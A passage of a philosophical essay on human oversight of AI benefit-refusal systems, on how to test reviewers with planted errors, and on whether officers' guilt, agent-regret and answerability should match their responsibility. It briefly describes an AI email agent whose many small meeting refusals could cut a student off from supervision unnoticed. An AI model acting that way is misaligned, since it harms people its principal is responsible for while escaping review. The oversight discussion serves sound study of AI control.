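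Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The distinction is sound, but it shows only that the new task is harder, and people do adapt to hard tasks. Their evidence of decline is also mixed. It includes developers' own accounts of tedious work and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used AI to write essays, a different task from oversight. An agency would have to measure whether benefits officers get worse at finding errors after a year with the system.

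One of the paper's six groups of remedies, behavioural monitoring, would help with this. The agency could measure what officers do by checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay constant, whether officers still ask for more information when the stakes are high, and whether they catch planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without doing the job. An officer who knows that the agency records review times can leave each file open for two minutes without reading it, though it is harder to cheat on a check that uses planted errors.

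### The case for keeping it

These objections don't show that families would be better off without a human in the process. The best reason to keep one is that the family often has information the system lacks. Suppose the system refuses a claim because the bank statement is too old, and the family phones to say it sent a new one last week. An officer with the authority to change the decision can find the statement and pay the claim within minutes. This officer doesn't have to judge the same file better than the system did, which is the task where the evidence on human checking is most discouraging.

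In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) accepts research showing that human oversight is unreliable, but argues that its quality depends on relations among the professionals who use a system, and on their relations with its developers and the people their decisions affect. She also warns that AI systems may weaken relations among professionals, because a confident-looking output gives them less reason to consult each other. On her view, an officer who can call the developer about a strange recommendation, and who sometimes meets claimants, is a better safeguard than one who only has a clearer display.

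The right to human intervention in Article 22 of the GDPR fits this argument well, because the claimant's request brings new information. The right doesn't fully replace routine checking, since some families will never appeal. They may not know they can, or may assume the refusal was correct. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining several kinds of oversight according to the stakes, with individual approval for large sums or vulnerable people. Refusals of income support are strong candidates for individual approval. The agency could let the system approve straightforward claims on its own to free officers' time.

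The routine check still has to work. Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight is effective, and submit both to public review. This is compatible with keeping the requirement, and Article 14 arguably supports this approach, since it requires systems that people can "effectively" oversee. It is still unclear what counts as effective oversight, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting clear standards for it as an unsolved problem.

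Neely proposes planting known errors, measuring how often reviewers catch them, and setting limits beyond which the machine must defer. The agency would need to plant a fair number of errors to estimate this rate precisely. If an officer catches seven out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the officer's true detection rate runs from about 35% to 93%. If a team of about equally good officers catches 70 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 60% and 79%. If the team catches far fewer even when it has plenty of time, the agency should give it better information or stop using the system to recommend refusals. Reminding the officers of their responsibility would cost less, but it would not enable them to see the errors.

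## Whether felt responsibility should match actual responsibility

An agency that reminds its officers of their responsibility is trying to change how they feel, so it needs some idea of how responsible they ought to feel. The obvious answer is exactly as responsible as they are. Something seems wrong when an officer shrugs off a refusal that was their fault, and also when a blameless officer loses sleep for months. The argument for this answer, the matching view, runs as follows:

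1. Someone who feels responsible for an outcome represents themselves as responsible for it.
2. A feeling that misrepresents its object is unfitting.
3. People should have fitting feelings and avoid unfitting ones.
4. So people should feel responsible for an outcome exactly as far as they are responsible for it.

The claim about misrepresentation is nearly true by definition, although some philosophers think an emotion's fittingness also depends on whether there is good reason to do what it motivates. The other claims are more doubtful, and the meaning of "responsible" is a problem even before anyone tests them.

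### What the feeling should match

How responsible someone should feel can depend on whether feelings should match causal contribution or moral accountability. An officer who confirms forty refusals without opening a file contributes almost nothing to the decisions but is accountable for them. If feelings should match contribution, the officer should feel almost nothing, and could justify feeling even less by reading less. But the officer should feel very bad about the people refused if feelings should match accountability.

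Actual contribution is a sensible standard for a person's belief about how far their own judgement shaped a decision. Douer and Meyer's students had such beliefs, and it was reasonable to ask how accurate they were. Felt responsibility needs a different standard, because someone who contributed little to an outcome may still have to prevent it, answer for it or regret it.

Accountability also may not divide into shares the way contribution does. Kiener imagines an engineer, Carol, whose software makes a self-driving car speed up on clear roads but sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. The car's owner, Dan, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Neither choice would have caused a crash by itself, but together they cause one on a foggy day.

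Kiener argues that dividing responsibility between Carol and Dan in proportion to their contributions confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing the whole outcome. If someone dies in the crash, no part of the death was caused by Carol alone, so she and Dan must each answer for all of it. A smaller contribution may make the obligation to answer less pressing, or make it reasonable to question the other person first, but it doesn't remove it.

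The family's loss of income is similar. If the officer, the manager and the developer each felt fully responsible for it, the total would be far more than 100%, but they might all be right.

Accountability is therefore the better candidate for what felt responsibility should match. But being accountable can mean deserving blame or only owing an explanation, and a person can feel terrible about a harm without thinking they deserve blame for it.

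### The lorry driver

Bernard Williams's best-known example is a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Williams expected the driver to feel something that no spectator could, which he called agent-regret. Sussman, in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, distinguishes it from ordinary regret and remorse. Anyone can regret the child's death, just as anyone can regret that the summer was too hot. Only someone who thinks they did wrong can feel remorse, which includes accepting an obligation to make amends.

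As with remorse, only the person who did the harm can feel agent-regret. It also makes that person want to make amends personally, so a payment from a common insurance fund would not satisfy them. Unlike remorse, it involves no belief that they were at fault. The driver thus seems to feel responsible for something nobody can blame him for, and philosophers disagree about whether he is mistaken.

*The distress is fitting.* Williams thought it would be "a kind of insanity" never to feel this way. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* argues that the feeling need not be confused, because guilt attaches to faulty or wrongful behaviour, whereas agent-regret is regret for what one has done while recognising that one was not at fault. The driver correctly sees himself as the person who killed the child. This case fits the matching view only if "responsible" covers more than blame.

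Sussman also ends up defending agent-regret, for a more unusual reason. As the lorry approached, the driver was an innocent threat to the child, who would have been entitled to stop him by force. Bad luck had briefly made them enemies. Afterwards, the driver and the parents need to acknowledge together that they are back on ordinary moral terms, and they use apology because people have no ritual for this.

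*The distress is understandable but mistaken.* Before defending agent-regret, Sussman sets out the case against it. On this view, there may be only regret and remorse, and a faultless driver who reproaches himself has confused the two. The confusion might still reflect well on him. People judge themselves leniently, so a decent driver will suspect that he was at fault until someone less biased clears him. Failing to give an apology he owes is also worse than giving one he doesn't owe, and the minutes after the accident are the wrong time to argue his innocence to the parents.

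This account explains why the driver's friends are right to console him by saying he couldn't have stopped, and why everyone hopes his distress will fade. But neither fact proves that the distress was mistaken, because friends also try to ease grief, and grief also fades.

*The driver owes an answer but deserves no blame.* Kiener asks what the driver owes the parents, whatever he feels. On Kiener's account, the driver is answerable because he caused the death and, like every driver, had to guard against collisions, even though he took all the care anyone could expect. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, by analogy with legal offences that require no fault. Unlike under strict legal liability, evidence of care still protects the driver from blame. He may need to say only that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control, but he owes the parents that answer even if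 they already know it.

Kiener's argument starts from John Gardner's idea that when someone fails to do what a reason favours, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. The driver was trying to keep pedestrians safe, and a child died. The next best thing is to acknowledge the claim the child's parents have on him, and if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect them. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof.

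David Shoemaker disagrees because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. He adds that they need an opportunity to respond to the reasons against a harm, and the driver had none when the child ran out. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the driver had an earlier opportunity, when he could take precautions. This answers the point about opportunity. A critic could still say that the parents' claim to an explanation comes from ordinary decency after a death, and that calling it responsibility adds nothing, though the driver ought to have the same conversation with them either way.

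### A careful officer misled by the system

Suppose the officer reads the family's file, doubts the recommendation and asks for the evidence behind it. The system produces a summary that lists savings in an undeclared bank account. The account belongs to a stranger with the same name, but the officer has no way of finding this out. The officer confirms the refusal and learns the truth months later.

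If Williams is right, the officer's distress is fitting because their click took away the family's income. Guilt would be unfitting, since the officer did nothing wrong.

If agent-regret is a mistake, the officer still has reason not to dismiss it too quickly. After months of working with the system, the officer may find it hard to remember whether they weighed a particular recommendation or merely went along with it. A colleague could check the log to see what the officer opened and asked for. Once the colleague has cleared the officer, the distress should give way to ordinary regret.

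Under Kiener's account, which doesn't directly cover distress, the officer owes the family more than a witness would. Besides reporting what happened, the officer has to explain what seemed to justify the refusal, including the doubt, the request for evidence and the reason for believing the summary. The developer and the agency also owe answers, which will probably be longer than the officer's.

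Sussman's explanation applies less well here. The family could appeal the refusal, so the two sides never had to step outside ordinary moral rules. An apology from the officer would still be welcome, but it wouldn't serve to make peace between them.

These cases suggest replacing the single question of whether the officer feels "as responsible as they are" with one question for each attitude:

| Attitude | It fits if | Officer who left the file unread | Careful officer misled by the system |
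|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one's own judgement shaped the decision | It did | Does not fit | Fits in part |
| Guilt | One was at fault | Fits | Does not fit |
| Agent-regret | One's act did harm | Fits | Fits, if Williams is right |
| Sense of owing the family an answer | The family may ask for one | Fits | Fits, if Kiener is right |
| Sense of duty before the click | One has a duty to prevent wrongful refusals | Fits | Fits |

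This version of the matching view is much more plausible. It also removes an apparent paradox, because the careful officer can deeply regret the refusal and apologise for it without believing anything false about their fault.

### How much to feel

The matching view also says people should feel exactly as responsible as they are, which assumes there is a correct amount. Wolf (2001) gives reasons to doubt this in *The Moral of Moral Luck*. In her version of the example, two lorry drivers have equally neglected their brakes, which makes an accident ten percent more likely. One of them hits and kills a child who runs in front of his lorry. That driver has nightmares, can't drive for weeks and wants to do something for the family. The other gets home safely, reads about the accident in the paper, has his brakes checked and feels fine.

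On what Wolf calls the rationalist position, equal fault deserves equal blame, so the two drivers should blame themselves equally. The idea is an old one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* quotes Kant's claim that a good will would shine like a jewel even if it achieved nothing. But it is hard to say how much the drivers should blame themselves. People would be appalled if the first driver felt as untroubled as the second, and they would worry about the second driver's mental health if he had the first one's nightmares. Neither reaction alone suggests that both drivers should feel something in between.

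The same problem arises when two officers each confirm forty refusals on the same morning without reading them. One officer's refusals all turn out to be correct, while the other's include the mistaken refusal of the family. The officers were equally careless, yet it would be strange if they felt the same.

Wolf agrees with the rationalist that the two deserve equal blame, but she thinks the one who did harm has to feel and do something more, which shows a virtue that has no name. People with this virtue expect to answer for what they do, and they interpret that broadly when someone has to bear a loss. For example, they offer to pay for a vase they broke even if it is unclear whether they were at fault. The virtue is partly generosity and partly an acceptance that one's life includes one's effects on other people as well as one's intentions. Like other virtues, it can go too far, and taking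 responsibility for more and more distant harms does not make someone better.

A defender of the matching view could accept most of this. Only the second officer has a loss to answer for, so the two officers' feelings about outcomes should differ even if their faults are equal. The claim that felt responsibility should match actual responsibility "exactly" is harder to defend. Wolf points out that no principle connects a degree of blameworthiness with a particular amount of guilt, so something else must help determine how much guilt a person feels.

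Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish the shape of an emotion, roughly whether it is the right kind for the situation, from its size, or how strong it is. The facts about an officer's conduct can show that guilt has the wrong shape if the officer was not at fault for a refusal. They can also rule out extreme sizes, such as mild annoyance at having left a family without income. Between those extremes, there is probably no fact for the size of the feeling to match.

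Sussman objects that Wolf doesn't say why her virtue should concern harms a person produces more than harms they fail to prevent, or whether people should take similar pride in good effects they never intended. He also argues that without self-reproach the virtue is just a personal kind of regret, which the driver's friends could share when they wish he hadn't been driving.

The complaint about self-reproach doesn't quite fit Wolf's position. She finds the separation of guilt from agent-regret too neat, because the two mix when a faulty action causes harm. The complaint about prevention is less serious for officers than for people in general, because preventing wrongful refusals is the officer's job, and the job determines which failures to prevent harm they are responsible for.

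### Taking responsibility for more than one's fault

In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011), David Enoch agrees with Williams that agent-regret is often appropriate, but he distinguishes being responsible for something from *taking* responsibility for it. Enoch argues that taking responsibility may be a normative power, like the power to make a promise, whereas Wolf describes a trait of character. A person could become responsible, by an act of will, for what their child or country did, or for the unforeseen effects of their own actions. On this view, the lorry driver is not responsible just after the accident, but he can become responsible by taking responsibility, and he ought to.

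If Enoch is right, the matching view gets the order wrong in some cases. A person sees that they should take responsibility, does so, and only then has a responsibility that the feeling can match.

One objection is that people can't create responsibility just by announcing it. Kiener thinks strict answerability resolves this, because the person who steps forward was already answerable, along with many others. By volunteering, that person permits people to question them first, which avoids an arbitrary choice among everyone who is answerable.

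That may work well when the volunteer is the head of the agency, but it is riskier when the volunteer is an officer. The people most willing to volunteer are likely to be the most conscientious or those with the least power to refuse. An early apology from one of them can end an inquiry that should have gone on to examine the purchasing department.

People also feel responsible for harms they had no part in. In *Feeling Responsible*, Ferguson (2024) imagines a student, Martha, who learns that her grandfather worked on the atomic bomb. She knows that she isn't to blame for the bombings, but she feels that they concern her more than they would a stranger. Ferguson calls this social-regret. It arises when someone knows that other people caused a harm and knows of their own social tie to those people. He prefers "regret" to "guilt" or "shame" because it doesn't suggest that Martha did anything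 wrong.

An officer could feel social-regret on learning that the system had wrongly refused hundreds of claims in another office. If they felt guilty instead, colleagues could rightly tell them to stop feeling guilty, but might also tell them to stop thinking about the refusals. Ferguson argues that social-regret leads people to consider their ties with those who did the harm and what they should now answer for. This officer might ask whether their own office uses the same settings.

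Ferguson notes one disagreement about the word "regret". Jacobson holds that regret always concerns a person's own errors and that an onlooker feels dismay instead. If he is right, Martha's feeling needs another name, but it could still prompt the same questions.

### Fittingness and usefulness

Even an accurate feeling may not be one that a person should have. Yao repeats D'Arms and Jacobson's 2000 warning to moral philosophers not to confuse whether an emotion is morally proper with whether it is fitting, a mistake they called the moralistic fallacy. A review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the difference with a racist joke. Amusement may be fitting if the joke is funny, even though there are moral reasons not to be amused.

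The matching view therefore needs a further argument that people should have fitting feelings. An officer's guilt might be fitting, but if it would stop them from handling the afternoon's claims well, they have a good reason to put it aside until the evening. An unfitting feeling can also be worth having. If feeling guilty about every wrongful refusal, including the unavoidable ones, made officers read the next file more carefully, the agency might want them to feel more guilt than is fitting.

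There is some reason to take this idea seriously, because it is easy to be careless when the person who suffers is a case number, and most people excuse themselves readily. *Silence, shame and abuse in health care* describes two ways in which staff respond to the uneasy sense of having wronged a patient. Some justify themselves, and nothing changes. Others acknowledge their shame, regret what they did, apologise and try to learn from it. This "regret feedback loop" is a theory from workshops with staff, not a measured effect. It also concerns staff who really had done wrong, so it supports feeling guilty only when one is guilty.

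Another finding suggests that extra guilt would not reach the people who most need it. In *Regret among primary care physicians*, doctors described diagnostic decisions that had gone badly, and in 27 of 29 cases they used strong words such as "horrified". They expressed stronger regret when the harm was serious, but their regret did not appear to depend on whether anyone could have prevented the harm. With so few cases, the survey could easily have missed a moderate link between regret and preventability. But if regret depends mainly on how serious the harm is, an agency that amplified its officers' regret would add more to that of a careful officer whose decision ended in disaster than to that of a careless officer who was lucky.

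Regret about patient care may also affect the health of staff. *Self-Rated Health and Sick Leave among Nurses and Physicians* reports two Swiss surveys with 775 respondents. Those whose most important regret about patient care was more intense rated their own health as worse, and nurses with more intense regret also took more sick leave. The surveys measured regret and health at the same time, so poor health may also have made regrets feel more intense.

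Researchers call health workers who suffer after harming a patient "second victims". In a Spanish survey, *The aftermath of adverse events*, 62.5% of respondents in primary care and 72.5% in hospitals had experienced this themselves or seen it in a colleague in the previous five years. Almost a third said that second victims had been unable to keep working and had needed time off. The percentages don't measure how many people suffered, because several respondents may have had the same colleague in mind. *Second victim*, a 2026 analysis of the concept, lists effects on professional performance as well as health. If distress makes people work worse, encouraging it to prevent mistakes could cause more of them.

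Exaggerated guilt could also distort decisions. Suppose a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful payment, and let p be the chance that a family is entitled to the money. The officer should pay when 10p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1 in 11 (about 9%). If the agency makes wrongful refusals feel three times as bad as they are, the officer will pay when 30p is greater than 1 − p, and the threshold drops to 1 in 31 (about 3%). The officer would then pay claims with a 5% chance of being valid, which should be refused.

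The distortion could equally go the other way. Overturning a recommendation makes the decision visibly the officer's own, while confirming it lets the officer put some of the blame on the system. An officer who dreads being responsible may decide that always agreeing with the software is safest, which is the behaviour the agency wanted to prevent.

Finally, some of the guilt would belong to other people. Porter and colleagues note that after an accident, the nearest human operator is often the easiest person to sue but often not the most culpable. They recommend asking whether the job demanded too much of that person or gave them conflicting duties. *Bad, mad, and cooked (2022)*, which discusses military teams of humans and AI systems, sets conditions of knowledge and control like those already described, and adds that any blame must take account of the organisation's duties.

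If an officer has only fifteen seconds to review each file, training them to feel guilty would not make the manager any less responsible, since responsibility isn't a fixed amount divided between the two. But it would lead the officer to believe they deserve to be a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failures of a system they have little control over.

The case for exaggerated guilt looks weak given these costs. Nobody has shown that exaggerated guilt reduces errors more than accurate guilt would, and an agency could hardly admit to its officers that it wanted them to feel worse than they should.

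### Strong duty before, accurate blame after

The agency can get most of what it wants from exaggerated guilt without the exaggeration. It wants officers to care about the outcome while they can still change it, and the relevant feeling at that stage is a sense of duty. An officer with an open file has a duty to protect the family from a wrongful refusal, and the family's income depends on the decision. A strong sense of duty is therefore accurate, even for the thirty-nine files where nothing turns out to be wrong.

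Forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility call for different judgements because people make those judgements at different points in time. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, describe forward-looking responsibility as an obligation to see to it that something happens, judged before it has happened. Following the philosopher Robert Goodin, they say this involves making sure a suitable process is under way, checking it from time to time and changing it if it stops working. Someone can do all this and still not achieve the result.

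The careful officer who believed the false summary is in that position. They took a demanding duty seriously and fulfilled it, and the family lost its income anyway. When the officer looks back, any guilt should depend on how they carried out the duty, not on how strong the duty was.

Keeping the two apart may be harder in practice than in theory. People who care intensely about a result beforehand tend to be the ones who suffer when it goes wrong, and expecting to feel guilty may be part of what keeps people careful. The agency can reduce the suffering afterwards, as the lorry driver's friends do, by having someone go through the case with the officer, establish what they could have known, and say clearly whether they were at fault. This review is only useful if the reviewer sometimes finds that the officer was at fault.

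An officer may also have a duty without the means to fulfil it. People sometimes take responsibility for things they can't yet control and then try to gain control of them, as in Van de Poel and Sand's examples of Nelson Mandela and Greta Thunberg. An officer with fifteen seconds per file could do this on a smaller scale by recording doubtful refusals, demanding more time and going to a union. Van de Poel and Sand think such commitments are often praiseworthy but not morally required. The agency can't use them as a substitute for giving officers enough time.

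### Two design proposals

One way to help people's felt responsibility match their actual responsibility is to make them think about their part in a decision before they complete it. Dina Babushkina's *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe* explains what they should think about. In one example, a person will adopt an animal if it is a dog, but knows only an AI system's estimate of how likely that is. The developer advertises a high success rate, but the system has learned to recognise wolves by the snow in the background of their photographs, so it could mistake a wolf on a lawn for a dog.

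Babushkina argues that philosophers of AI have concentrated on whom to hold responsible after an action. A person who is still deciding needs to ask how to avoid doing harm, including what reason the AI's output gives them to believe anything about this particular animal. On her account, someone who takes a responsible stance towards a decision made with AI must evaluate their reasons.

This suggests judging a prompt by where it directs the officer's attention. The message "You are responsible for this decision" directs it to the officer, while a question such as "Which document shows that this family is not entitled?" directs it to the reasons for the decision. The officer can't answer that question without opening the file. Such a question is more likely to improve the decision, and any increase in felt responsibility would follow from something the officer had done.

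Even well-chosen prompts have limits. The officer may be pasting in the same answer by the fortieth refusal. If there is no time to open the file, the question only reminds the officer of what they can't do, and widens the gap between how responsible they feel and how much control they have. Displaying the officer's causal contribution would be worse, because an officer who read that they had contributed 8% to the day's decisions might conclude that they were 8% responsible for the family's loss.

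The alternative is to change how much control people actually have. Baum and colleagues propose this for AI agents, which take too many small steps for anyone to approve each one. In their example, a research leader's AI agent answers her correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour. It declines low-priority meetings, and together these refusals may cut a student off from supervision without any single one revealing the problem.

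Checking every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, so Baum and colleagues have the leader exercise control before and after it acts. Beforehand, she specifies its purposes, the limits of its authority, what it should consider and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards, she looks for patterns in what it did and revises her instructions.

At the benefits agency, officers could help write such instructions. They might require the system to ask for a new bank statement before recommending refusal over an old one, and to send any account matched by name alone to a person for checking. Once a week they would examine the refusals as a group, and they could change the instructions.

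The arrangement also makes it clearer who should feel what. If the officers wrote careless instructions or never looked at the results, they are at fault and guilt is appropriate. If the instructions were sound but the system ignored them, the provider has to answer for the result. If everyone did their part and a family still lost its income, Baum and colleagues hold that those who set the instructions owe the family an answer but deserve no blame. Luck still plays a part, because even careful instructions may not cover the next unusual case.

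Baum and colleagues concede that written instructions and regular reviews can give an appearance of control while nobody changes anything. They say their framework makes this easier to detect but doesn't prevent it. Their example leaves out a difficulty that most workplaces would face. The research leader owns her agent and sets its terms, whereas at an agency the manager would probably write the instructions and the officer would go on clicking. Control would then move to the manager, and the officer would be right to feel less responsible than before.

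Changing how much control people have won't automatically change how they feel. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, feelings seemed to follow the control people thought they had. Officers who gained real authority might still feel like spectators until someone showed them a refusal that their own rule had stopped. Prompts therefore have a useful second role, provided that the agency changes the officers' control first. Baum and colleagues conclude that an agency that can't give anyone enough control to oversee a system properly should postpone using it, at least where the risks are high.
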